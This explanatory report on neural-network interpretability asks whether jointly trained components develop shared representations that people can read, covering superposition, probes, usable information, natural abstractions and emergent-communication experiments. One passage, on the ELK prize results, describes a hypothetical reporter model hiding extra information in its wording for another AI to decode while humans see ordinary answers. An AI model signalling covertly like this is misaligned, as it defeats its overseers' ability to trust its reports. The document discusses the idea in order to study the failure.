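# Whether the parts of a neural network must learn representations that other parts can read

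## What it means for one part of a network to read another

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The steps in between come from a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, and not from a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those steps are.

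The early parts of a neural network produce numbers that later parts use, and all the parts are trained together. Some researchers argue that this joint training forces each part to encode information in a form the other parts can use, and that such a form should also be easier for people to understand. Others doubt one or both of these claims. Much of the disagreement depends on what "read" means and whether the reader is another part of the network or a person.

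### A network small enough to work out by hand

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer.

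Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared weights to the instructions of a computer program and activations to its memory. Each weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so nobody can say what the weight means without knowing what both activations represent.

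Take a network with one input $x$, one hidden neuron, one output neuron, and no biases or nonlinear function. The hidden activation is $h = wx$ and the output is $y = vh$. Suppose the weights start at $w = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, and the right output for $x = 1$ is 2. The network computes $h = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, so the squared error is 1.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, works out how the error would change if each weight moved a little, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Here the slope of the error is $2(y-2)vx = -4$ for $w$ and $2(y-2)h = -1$ for $v$. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ rises to 0.9 and $v$ to 2.1, so the output becomes 1.89 and the error drops to about 0.01.

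The slope for $w$ contains $v$, so how the hidden neuron changes depends on what the output neuron does with its activation. If the same step starts from $v = -2$, $w$ falls to −0.7 and $v$ moves to −1.7, which gives an output of 1.19, also on its way to 2. Both networks are learning the same task, but one now represents an input of 1 as a positive activation and the other as a negative one, and neither sign is more correct. However, connecting the hidden neuron of the first network to the output neuron of the second gives $0.9 \times -1.7 = -1.53$, which is further from the target than either network's output was before training.

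That sign convention is a very small example of a private code, an encoding that only the components trained together with it can use. A component is any part of a network that takes in activations and produces new ones, such as a layer, a group of neurons or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). The opposite of a private code is a shared format, an encoding that several components write and read.

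### Concepts as directions

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and their activations on a given input form a vector, which is a list of numbers. A representation is a pattern in this vector that carries a piece of information, and it can be spread across several neurons. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a network encodes a concept as a direction in the space of activations, that the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength, and that the directions add up when several concepts are present.

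Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the two concepts "cat" and "happy". Some made-up numbers show how it works. In a layer of two neurons, let the direction for "cat" be $(1, 0)$ and the direction for "happy" be $(1, 1)$. A text in which "cat" has strength 3 and "happy" strength 2 produces the activations

$$3\,(1,0) + 2\,(1,1) = (5, 2).$$

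A neuron in the next layer with weights $(1, -1)$ computes $5 - 2 = 3$, the strength of "cat". Another with weights $(0, 1)$ computes 2, the strength of "happy". Both readings are exact, even though the first neuron in the layer they read responds to both concepts. The weights that read "cat" differ from the direction that writes it, $(1, 0)$. A neuron with $(1, 0)$ as its weights would compute 5, because it would add the strength of "happy" to that of "cat". To read one concept exactly, a neuron needs weights that respond to that concept and cancel the others.

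Every neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give this as one reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. If the previous layer encodes a concept as a direction, a neuron can pick it out in a single step, whereas other encodings may take several layers to unpack. Their view that other encodings are generally inefficient for networks is an intuition, and they note that such encodings can be built.

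Reading is harder when a layer carries more concepts than it has neurons, which is known as superposition. The concepts' directions must then overlap, so some leakage is unavoidable, and how much can be recovered depends on the reader. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two concepts in one neuron. Each concept is either on (1) or off (0), and the activation is the first minus the second. A pair of ReLU neurons can read both concepts, with one responding when the activation is positive and the other when it is negative. The pair fails only when both concepts are on, because the activation is then zero, just as it is when both are off. If each concept is on 1% of the time, independently, this reader accounts for about 99% of the variation in each. The best plain weighted sum accounts for half, however rare the concepts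 are.

Garg and colleagues derive a general bound on the number of neurons needed for reading by weighted sums. They require the reader to recover every concept to a fixed accuracy on every input that has at most $k$ concepts active. The number of neurons required grows roughly in proportion to $k$ if the reader is a sophisticated search procedure, but roughly with $k^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, if it uses weighted sums. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the weighted sum, which turns the reader into an ordinary neuron, does not help much. The bound does not apply to the two-concept example, which allows errors on the rare inputs where both concepts are on. A network can probably work despite such errors, so the bound is best taken as the number of neurons needed for perfect reliability.

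### Information that is present and information that is usable

Classical information theory doesn't distinguish between these readers, because it measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn about one variable from another. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an encrypted message intercepted from an opponent. In the classical sense, the message contains a lot of information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would break the cipher, but it is nearly worthless to anyone who can't break it.

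Their remedy is to name the reader in the definition. Let $X$ be the thing read, $Y$ the thing to predict, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method $f$ takes in $x$ and assigns probabilities to the possible values of $Y$. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available method,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

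and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity when the reader has no message at all. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore the message, so the quantity is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the formula reduces to the classical measure.

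Suppose the opponent is equally likely to attack or wait, and the message contains the decision. Without the message, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A reader with the key has no uncertainty left, so the usable information is 1 bit. A reader who can do nothing with the cipher still faces even odds and gets 0 bits. A third reader can't decrypt the message but has noticed that orders to attack run longer, and guesses correctly nine times in ten. That reader gets about 0.53 bits.

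Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create information in the classical sense. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its content but lets someone who reads only ordinary prose understand it. Similarly, the layers of a network can make information usable to later layers. Alain and Bengio (2016) measured this in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, while the network itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio used linear probes, which could form only weighted sums of the activations, and compared them to thermometers placed at different points in the network.

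In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of photographs. After the first block of layers the error was 94%, and it fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. The layers turned information already in the photograph into a form that a weighted sum can use, since no layer can add information about the photograph.

It is less clear whether this regularity supports the idea that components must learn representations that other components can read. Alain and Bengio point out that the training objective acts directly on the last layer, and that earlier layers become readable as a by-product. They also found that some readability exists before training. In a small network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had random weights. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that training made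 a representation more readable, unless the same probe does worse on an untrained network.

### Three kinds of reader

In this report, a reader is anything that uses a representation, whether another component of the same network, another network, or a person with tools.

A neuron can read the layer before it only through one weighted sum and one nonlinear step, with weights that training has already fixed. A component further on can also use the processing done by the layers in between. A component must also be able to use what it reads in further computation, and this can fail even when reading succeeds. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) shows that a threshold on a weighted sum may detect each of two properties even when no single further layer can make the presence of both detectable by such a threshold.

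When the reader is another network, researchers usually allow some help, as in stitching, where a small trained connector joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that the loss in performance after stitching measures the usable information that the receiving network's own activations offer its late layers beyond what the connector can supply from the other network. The result depends on how flexible the connector is, so two representations that look unrelated through a rigid connector may be equivalent through a more flexible one. It also depends on direction, since network A may be able to use B's activations even when B cannot use A's.

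People need tools to interpret a network's activations, and the most common is the probe. A probe shows at most that the information is there in a form the probe can use, a limit that matters for several of the cases. To find out whether the network also uses the information, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and check whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted. In the cat example, subtracting $3\,(1,0)$ from $(5,2)$ leaves $(2,2)$, so the "cat" reading drops to 0 and the "happy" reading stays at 2. If the network then stops treating the text as being about cats and its behaviour is otherwise unchanged, later components were using the "cat" direction.

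Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include both kinds of test in their definition of a representation. Adapting criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they require that the activations carry information about a property, that removing that information worsens the network's performance, and that inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong makes the network mistake an input for one that has the property.

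A person reading a representation has to say what it is about, while a component only needs numbers it can use. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump of its data, which contains at least as much information but in which a person could not recognize the lion. Software can convert that data into a picture, and people already know what lions look like. But a representation inside a network may stand for something that no one has a word for. Probes are of limited help in that case, because the researcher must choose the property before training the probe.

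### The claim in three strengths

The weak claim is that components can read some of the representations other components produce. This is hard to deny, because if later components could not use anything the earlier ones produced, the output would not depend on the input.

The strong claim is that all representations must be readable by other components, and its strength depends on which components count as "other". If a single partner is enough, the tiny network's sign convention meets the requirement, and the strong claim adds little to the weak one. It adds something substantial only if representations must also be readable by components that did not adapt to the particular component that wrote them. A network would then need shared formats throughout, and the claim would be refuted by a single code that is important to the network's computation but readable only by components that adapted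 to its writer.

The claim about people, that they can read whatever other components can read, doesn't follow from the strong claim. Every layer of a network might share a format that encodes quantities no person understands. Elhage and colleagues allow for this. They decline to define features as properties that people understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network depends on but that people could not grasp even with good explanations. They call the opposite hope Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to a system's behaviour, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both as conjectures, without arguing that they are true, but hold that interpreting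 networks depends on at least the weak one.

Researchers can settle this last claim for a particular representation by making sense of it. If they fail, the claim remains open, because the concept may be beyond human understanding, or it may be an ordinary concept encoded in a way that needs a probe nobody has tried yet.

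## The argument from learning together, and the objections to it

The argument for shared formats starts from how networks train. Quintin Pope, an interpretability researcher, made it around the start of 2022 as part of a broader claim that people could build networks that perform well and are much easier to interpret than existing ones. His main evidence for this broader claim came from brains. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that passing a current through certain regions of a rat's brain rewarded the animal and changed its behaviour. They did this with electrodes far larger than the circuits they were stimulating, and they could not copy or pause a brain. Brains had not evolved to be easy to interpret either, so Pope concluded that capable systems can be readable by accident and that deliberate effort should make them more readable.

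One critic replied that brains are a special case because they have to survive blows and parasites, which favours redundancy. A highly optimized network, the critic said, is more like the shortest program that does a given task. Such a program would work, but its author couldn't change any of it without redesigning the rest. Pope agreed that this would be terrible, and took it as a reason to think that training produces something else. Training constantly changes every part of a network, so Pope argued that circuits (groups of components that do one job together) must have representations that are flexible, robust and "mutually interpretable to other circuits". Otherwise, the circuits couldn't develop together quickly.

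He also compared neural networks to software when discussing eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. If circuits depend on each other in many complicated ways, a large change to one disrupts every circuit that uses its output, whereas consistent interfaces between circuits let gradient descent make such a change without disrupting the others. Programmers value documentation and well-designed interfaces for the same reason, and more so as a project grows.

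Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Every part of a network keeps changing during training.
2. A change in how one part represents information disturbs the parts that read it.
3. Networks whose parts exchange information in stable, consistent formats therefore learn faster, and training tends to produce them.
4. Such networks are also easier for people to interpret.

Pope's confidence in the third premise varied. In the discussion of ELK, he wrote that more interpretable representations may improve learning. He was firmer in his reply to the critic, where he promised a later post on why systems that are easy to optimize tend to be interpretable, and why highly optimized networks learn to make themselves more interpretable. As evidence, he cited language models' reuse of their input embeddings, the vectors that represent input words, when later layers represent the words the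 model is about to produce. He used "interpretable" to cover both understanding the algorithm a system runs and being able to change its internal states with predictable effects. Stable interfaces help with the second fairly directly, since changing a representation with a fixed meaning should have a predictable result. They help with understanding the algorithm only if someone can find out what the representations mean.

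### Modules and data formats

Thane Ruthenis reached a similar conclusion without relying on the speed of learning. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, he imagines a customer ordering sculptures from an artist. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the two can refer to them by number, provided that "1" always means the same sculpture. If there are too many to list, but each is a combination of parts, a message can specify details such as the number of figures and the expression on the first face, provided that each term keeps its meaning from one order to the next. These rules form a data format, and an outsider who learned them could read every message, including orders nobody had placed before.

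Ruthenis expects the specialized modules of a network to end up in the same position. He compares interpreting a network to working out what a set of unknown programs do. This is easy if the programs are written in Python, but extremely hard if they were made by randomly altering machine code until it worked, because each one has its own structure and must be worked out from scratch. If the programs share an unknown language, deciphering it may be as hard as working out one of the random programs, but afterwards every program written in it is about as easy to understand as one in Python. Consistent interfaces would put at least part of a network in this third situation.

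Ruthenis expects a common format only in some parts of a network. In his view, a capable system would have a world-model (a store of concepts about how things are), a planner, and many small heuristics that respond to particular situations. The heuristics would have consistent inputs and outputs, but their internals could be entirely ad hoc. The world-model is the best candidate for a common format. In the sequel, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that the planner and the heuristics must all be able to use any concept in the world-model, so the concepts need consistent encodings.

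Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from language models is mixed. When researchers changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there. But when asked about Rome, the model didn't mention the tower, although it should have if it kept all its information about Rome in one place. He suspects that current models either have a unified world-model that researchers have failed to see or aren't yet capable enough to need one. Both explanations are possible, but they make the prediction hard to test on current systems.

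### How readers hold a representation in place

Part of the argument can be made exact. Let a component write a representation $h$, and let $k$ readers use it, with reader $i$ computing a value $m_i$ from it. If $h$ affects the network's error $L$ only through these readers, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}.$$

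The gradient of the error at the representation $h$ is a sum with one term per reader. For a reader that forms a weighted sum, $m_i = u_i \cdot h$, the term is its weights $u_i$ multiplied by the slope of the error with respect to $m_i$. Training changes the writer's weights according to the total.

Suppose $h = (2, 1)$, where the first activation carries a quantity A with value 2 and the second a quantity B with value 1. Nine readers have the weights $(0,1)$, need B, and correctly read 1. A tenth has the same weights but needs A, so it reads 1 where it should read 2. Let the error be half the sum of the squared mistakes. If the second activation rises by $\delta$, the error becomes

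$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\delta)^2 + \tfrac{9}{2}\,\delta^2,$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 0.1$. Without the other nine readers, the representation would move all the way to $\delta = 1$ to suit the tenth. With them, it moves a tenth of the way, and further movement makes the total error worse.

The tenth reader can also change its own weights. Its gradient is its mistake times the representation, $-1 \times (2,1)$, so a step of size 0.2 takes its weights from $(0,1)$ to $(0.4, 1.2)$, and it now reads $0.8 + 1.2 = 2$. These weights fit this one input, but over many inputs, with A and B varying separately, only the weights $(1, 0)$ keep working, and they read A from where it already is. A comment on *Internal Interfaces* makes the same point about modules, that a new module could more easily learn the protocol two others already use than invent one and teach it to them.

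The sum works against a change only when the change would help some readers and hurt others. If all ten readers would do better with the same change, the pull on the representation is ten times as strong as the pull from one reader, and the change happens sooner. Readers with no errors contribute nothing until the representation starts to move. Having many readers therefore preserves whatever code they have come to depend on.

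### A different code that works equally well

Nothing so far favours one code over another. To see how far the freedom goes, let the writer turn its whole representation by 90 degrees, using the matrix

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q\,(2,1) = (-1, 2).$$

In this example, one reader needs A, another needs B and a third needs their sum. The table gives their readings before the turn, after only the writer has turned its code, and after the readers have turned their weights to match.

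| Reader needs | Original weights | Original reading | Writer turns alone | Turned weights | Both turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| A + B | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | (−1, 1) | 3 |

When only the writer turns, the squared mistakes add up to $9 + 1 + 4 = 14$. When everyone turns, the network computes exactly what it did before. This holds for any rotation and any number of such readers, because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity:

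$$(Q u_i) \cdot (Q h) = u_i^\top Q^\top Q\, h = u_i \cdot h.$$

The two networks also learn at the same speed. If one starts training as a rotated copy of the other, its gradients are rotated copies too, so it remains a rotated copy after every step of plain gradient descent. If the random starting weights have no preferred direction, every rotation of the final code is equally likely. So even if premise 3 is true and training strongly favours a stable shared format, that gives no reason to expect any particular format.

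Some features of real networks restrict this freedom. If a ReLU stood between the writer and its readers, it would turn the −1 above into 0 and destroy information. Even then, the neurons could be reordered or rescaled by positive factors without changing what the network computes, as long as the readers compensated. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, which breaks the exact symmetry between rotated copies. Some changes of code also affect learning without changing the function. If the writer shrinks an activation tenfold and the readers enlarge their weights tenfold, the output stays the same but the slopes for all the weights involved change. Training can therefore favor some formats, such as evenly scaled ones, for reasons unrelated to whether people can read them.

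A rotation is only a mild obstacle to a person, who can train a probe as easily on the rotated activations as on the original ones. It mainly prevents people from interpreting neurons one at a time or reusing labels from one network in another. The content of the code is a bigger worry, because the calculation doesn't depend on what A and B stand for. They could be "cat" and "happy", or two statistical regularities that no one has noticed, and the readers would constrain how they are represented just as strongly.

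### Whether training has to produce tidy interfaces

The second premise invites the reply that readers adapt too. If the writer and its readers all change at every step, a shifting code need not disturb anyone. The one-neuron network of the previous section, with output $vw$ for an input of 1, shows how much truth there is in this. After one step, its output was

$$(w + \Delta w)(v + \Delta v) = wv + v\,\Delta w + w\,\Delta v + \Delta w\,\Delta v,$$

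or $1 + 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 1.89$. Gradient descent works out the slope for each weight as if all the others stood still, so it accounts for the middle two terms and misses the last. That last term is the disturbance that comes from changing the writer and the reader together. Here it is small, though it grows with the square of the step size, and a step five times as large would make it 1.

So the second premise is right, but the size of the disturbance varies. A writer with one reader can keep changing its code throughout training while the reader adjusts in small steps. A writer with many readers has a gradient term for each of them, and the terms from readers that already decode the current code well oppose changes to it. This suggests that shared formats are most likely where many components read the same thing and that private codes can survive between pairs, which is not enough to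 support the strong claim.

The third premise makes two claims, that stable formats speed up learning and that training tends to produce them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because gradient descent reduces the present error without regard to how easy the network will be to improve later. The first could still lead to the second, because parts that improve readily may end up contributing most to the network's output, and researchers keep the architectures that train well. Pope pointed to vanishing and exploding gradients, where the slopes for some weights become too small or too large to be useful and performance suffers. This is a good example of a network that is hard to improve, but researchers usually fix the problem through design choices, so it doesn't show that networks learn to make themselves easier to train.

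Human software provides a partial test, because people have optimized some of it for decades. In the comments on *Internal Interfaces*, a programmer who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, the storage engine of the MySQL database, doubted that large working systems need clear modules at all. His example was `row_search_mvcc()`, a function that runs in the inner loop of almost every query that retrieves data. It works, even though it has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. He thought it had become this way because programmers had spent twenty years choosing the easiest fix available, which is usually to reuse some existing variable or combination of variables. He suspected that a neuron would similarly connect directly to any other neuron that supplied useful information, unless the architecture prevented it.

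Another commenter answered that 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole codebase, so the codebase may well be modular. The function contains notes that divide it into five phases, and its conditions each combine perhaps four to eight terms, whereas a tangled program would use a large share of its variables at once. This is a fair answer, but the commenter acknowledged that nobody has a good definition of modularity, and the looser the definition, the less we learn from calling a program modular. Five phases can still pass information to each other through variables that make no sense anywhere else. Programmers wrote the notes because they had to read and maintain the code. In ordinary training, nobody has to read the network, and nothing would reward it for labelling its parts.

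### From other components to people

Pope himself wrote that being interpretable to gradient descent is very different from being interpretable to humans, and this is the distinction that matters most for the fourth premise. His way of closing this gap was to train a model whose representations many different systems could use, with people as a special case. The idea has some force, because each additional kind of system that must read the representations rules out some private codes. It would be stronger if those systems resembled people in the relevant respects.

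The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a related plan could fail. Several entrants to the centre's competition had proposed training a "reporter", a model that answers questions about what another AI system knows, and rewarding it when its answers help a second AI. The centre's counterexample was a reporter that hides extra information in its choice of wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. The second AI would learn to decode this information, while a person would see only ordinary answers. Entrants suggested ways to limit such signalling, and the centre needed more pessimistic assumptions to defeat the better ones. These are thought experiments, but they show that a message that is useful to another network isn't necessarily readable to a person, even when it is in English.

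Pope's remarks on dropout are a smaller example. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of neurons at each step. In his reply to the critic, Pope cited it as a reason to think that networks are robust to internal disruption, but in his original case for optimism he had called it very bad for interpretability. With 10% dropout, a concept that depends on one neuron vanishes one time in ten, whereas a concept spread over three vanishes completely only one time in a thousand. The network therefore gains from spreading a concept over several neurons. This makes the concept more dependable for the parts of the network that read it but harder for a person to inspect by eye, though a probe might still recover it.

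Steven Byrnes, another researcher, objected that people may be unable to understand some concepts however good their tools are. He distinguished between finding clues about what a network is doing and understanding it fully. Someone who wants to know whether an AI is thinking about blueberries could train a classifier on its activations, and the result would be imperfect but useful. But Byrnes doubted that he could ever understand the concepts in the physicist Edward Witten's head when Witten thinks about string theory, beyond a vague sense of how they relate. If a person can be unable to understand another person's concepts, it's hard to see why people should be able to understand all of a network's.

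Pope thought the difference was a matter of degree, and suggested that people might eventually learn a network's concepts by receiving its activations through a channel with more capacity than the eye, perhaps a direct connection to the brain. This might work, but it changes the claim, because the person would learn to read the code through long exposure, much as a component does. The fourth premise was meant to establish that networks are easier to understand for people as they are now.

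A network also has knowledge that it never puts into a message. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate enough to help in beating the program, but no rule in the program stated this, and the habit resulted from many other rules working together. Dennett called such knowledge tacit, and *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applies the idea to neural networks. A network might look up an explicit rule for how knights move, but something must then apply the rule. If that always took another explicit rule, the process would never end, so some components must behave in the right way without looking up a rule.

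The essay's clearest case is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it ranks one move above another because of the results of a very long search, the ranking is recorded somewhere, but the reason may be found only in the system as a whole. The search in AlphaZero is a separate algorithm written by programmers, and the essay's author would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. Even so, the example shows a limit to the argument from learning together, which concerns what components pass to each other. Some of a network's knowledge may lie in the operations its components perform.

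Even explicit messages can be obscure when they track something internal to the computation. The essay's example is a variable that counts how many times a program has gone round a loop. Other parts of the program read it constantly, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Someone trying to label it from the examples that activate it would probably fail, though its meaning would be obvious once they understood the loop.

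### Natural abstractions as the missing premise

The argument lacks a reason to expect that people have, or could acquire, concepts for the quantities a network encodes. The natural abstraction hypothesis would supply one. As Ruthenis states it in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, efficient abstractions are largely a feature of the world, and less so of whoever is describing it. Different AI systems should therefore converge on the same concepts, and these should make sense to people, who either use them already or would eventually have arrived at them. Ruthenis treats this as a separate argument from the one about interfaces.

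John Wentworth and David Lorell are among those trying to make the hypothesis precise. In outline, an abstraction is a summary $\Lambda$ of many low-level parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ that meets two conditions. Once $\Lambda$ is known, the parts tell an observer nothing more about each other,

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \Lambda),$$

and the parts carry $\Lambda$ redundantly, so that an observer can recover it from many different selections of them.

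A made-up wood shows why this might lead observers to agree. Its trees are all the same species, which is equally likely to be either of two. Nine in ten trees of the first species grow tall, against one in ten of the second. Someone who sees one tall tree should raise the probability that the next is tall from 0.5 to 0.82. Someone who already knows that the trees are of the first species puts that probability at 0.9 whatever the last tree looked like, so the species satisfies the first condition. An observer who measures three trees and goes with the majority identifies the species correctly about 97% of the time. Two observers who measure different sets of three will both be right about 94% of the time, and measuring more trees would bring that figure as close to 100% as they liked. They can therefore arrive at the same concept without sharing data or communicating.

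If the world is mostly like this, the argument from learning together is much easier to make. The structure of the world determines which concepts are worth learning, having many readers keeps the encoding of each concept stable, and a person with a probe accounts for whatever rotation the network learned. A commenter on *Internal Interfaces* goes further and suggests that, in some versions of the hypothesis, looking for modules that exchange little information should also turn up places where the information is in human concepts. The commenter called this hand-wavy and offered it as something to formalize.

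The wood is an easy example because it has only one hidden variable worth finding. Ruthenis points out that people can be grouped by country or by profession, and that summaries by ethnicity won't yield the concept of a mathematician. Both groupings are useful and reflect real regularities. An objector replied that an AI might divide the same world in several ways, weight them differently, and leave some out entirely depending on its training. Ruthenis accepted that a system would learn only the abstractions it can use, but he thought most of the concepts that matter for making AI safe were definite enough to be learned anyway. That is plausible for trees and dogs but much less certain for human values, which he agreed might be too muddled to count as a single concept.

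Another commenter listed three conditions for the hypothesis to help a human reader: the concept must have a natural abstraction, the AI must learn it faithfully and not settle for a simpler approximation, and people must be able to understand it. The dispute is over the last condition, so the argument extends to people only if the hypothesis includes a claim about human abilities as well as about the world. Pope saw this difficulty. He expected the abstractions of systems at about human level to match human ones reasonably well, but thought more capable systems could presumably form superhuman abstractions that apply to more situations. Encouraging early results might then stop holding as systems improved.

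By 2025, Ruthenis had changed his approach. *Research Agenda* still assumes that the world has an objective structure that people can follow in simple steps, and allows that neural networks may contain neat structures that reflect it. But it says that people don't know how to decode those structures, and describes the encodings as alien. Ruthenis now proposes to develop a different process that would compress large amounts of data into a model of the world. The model's format would be readable because a person would choose it, using a language people can already read, such as Python, and the process would define any new terms step by step from there.

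## Agents that invent a code: does having more readers make it more regular?

The argument about many readers is hard to test inside a large network, because researchers can't easily add or replace the readers of a representation there. Both are easy when the writer and its readers are separate networks, as in research on emergent communication, where networks have to invent a code to solve a task together.

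### The sender-receiver game

Most of the experiments use a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One round goes like this:

1. The sender, a neural network, takes in an object, such as a red circle, and puts out a short string of symbols. The symbols mean nothing at the start of training.
2. The receiver, another network, takes in the string but not the object. It has to pick the object from a set of candidates or name its properties.
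3. If the receiver is right, both networks get a reward, and training makes them more likely to do the same again.

Gradient descent requires calculating how small changes in the message would affect the error, but a symbol can't change by a small amount. The sender therefore usually learns by trial and error. It picks messages partly at random, and training raises the probability of those that earned a reward.

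Suppose there are nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, and each message is two symbols long, with each symbol being a, b or c. Here are two codes the networks could learn.

| | Regular: circle | Regular: square | Regular: triangle | Irregular: circle | Irregular: square | Irregular: triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | aa | ab | ac | ab | bb | bc |
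| Green | ba | bb | bc | cc | ba | ac |
| Blue | ca | cb | cc | aa | cb | ca |

In the regular code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In the irregular code, the symbols have no meaning of their own. For example, a message starts with b if the object is a red square, a red triangle or a green square. But every object has its own message, so a receiver that has learned the irregular code is right every time, and the agents earn the same reward with either code.

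The difference shows up when the networks meet an object they never saw in training, such as a blue triangle. With the regular code, the sender has already learned to put c first for blue things and c second for triangles, and the receiver has learned what both mean, so "cc" can work at the first attempt. With the irregular code, nothing in the other eight messages connects "ca" with a blue triangle.

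Researchers call a regular code compositional, and often measure how regular a code is with topographic similarity. They take every pair of objects and check whether objects that differ in more properties also have messages that differ more. The resulting correlation is 1 for the regular code above and 0 for the irregular one.

### One reader and a code that works

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a two-way version of the game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or filled). One network, the answerer, received the object, and the other, the questioner, received the two properties it had to report. They exchanged symbols for two rounds, and then the questioner named the object's values for those properties. Kottur and colleagues trained the networks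 on 80% of the objects, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with tighter limits on communication.

| Symbols for the questioner | Symbols for the answerer | Does the answerer remember round one? | Both properties right, familiar objects | Both properties right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

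When each network had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols together as an ID for the whole object. Three symbols for the questioner and twelve for the answerer are exactly enough for one symbol per property and one per value, but the networks didn't use them that way. The questioner encoded its whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer's second symbol could be interpreted only together with its first.

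Only the tightest limits produced something like language. Under those limits, the questioner had one symbol each for "shape", "colour" and "style", and the answers kept their meaning from one round to the next. A person still had to know the question to understand the answer, because the same symbol meant "blue" after a question about colour and "triangle" after a question about shape.

Each network had a single partner in all three settings, so the number of readers can't explain why the code became regular. The limits on vocabulary and memory made it regular, but Kottur and colleagues tightened both at once in the last setting, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

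### Replacing the reader

In Li and Bowling (2019), *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, the sender had to keep teaching its code to new receivers. Each object had one of eight colours and one of four shapes, each message had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and the receiver chose among five candidates.

Li and Bowling first checked that regular codes are easier to teach. They wrote one perfectly regular code and made 100 irregular ones by shuffling which message went with which object. New receivers learned the regular code much faster.

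They then let the networks invent their own codes. In one condition, the sender had the same receiver for all 300,000 training steps. In the other, a newly initialized receiver took over every 6,000 steps, so the sender had 50 receivers in total. Both conditions ended with a success rate of around 97%. Averaged over 1,000 runs, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. New receivers also learned the codes from the replacement condition more quickly. Replacing receivers made the codes modestly more regular, but most were still far from perfectly regular.

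Li and Bowling expected a group of receivers of different ages to work even better. But when they replaced the receivers one at a time, topographic similarity reached only 0.57 with two receivers and about 0.56 with ten. When they replaced them all at once, it returned to 0.59 for both group sizes.

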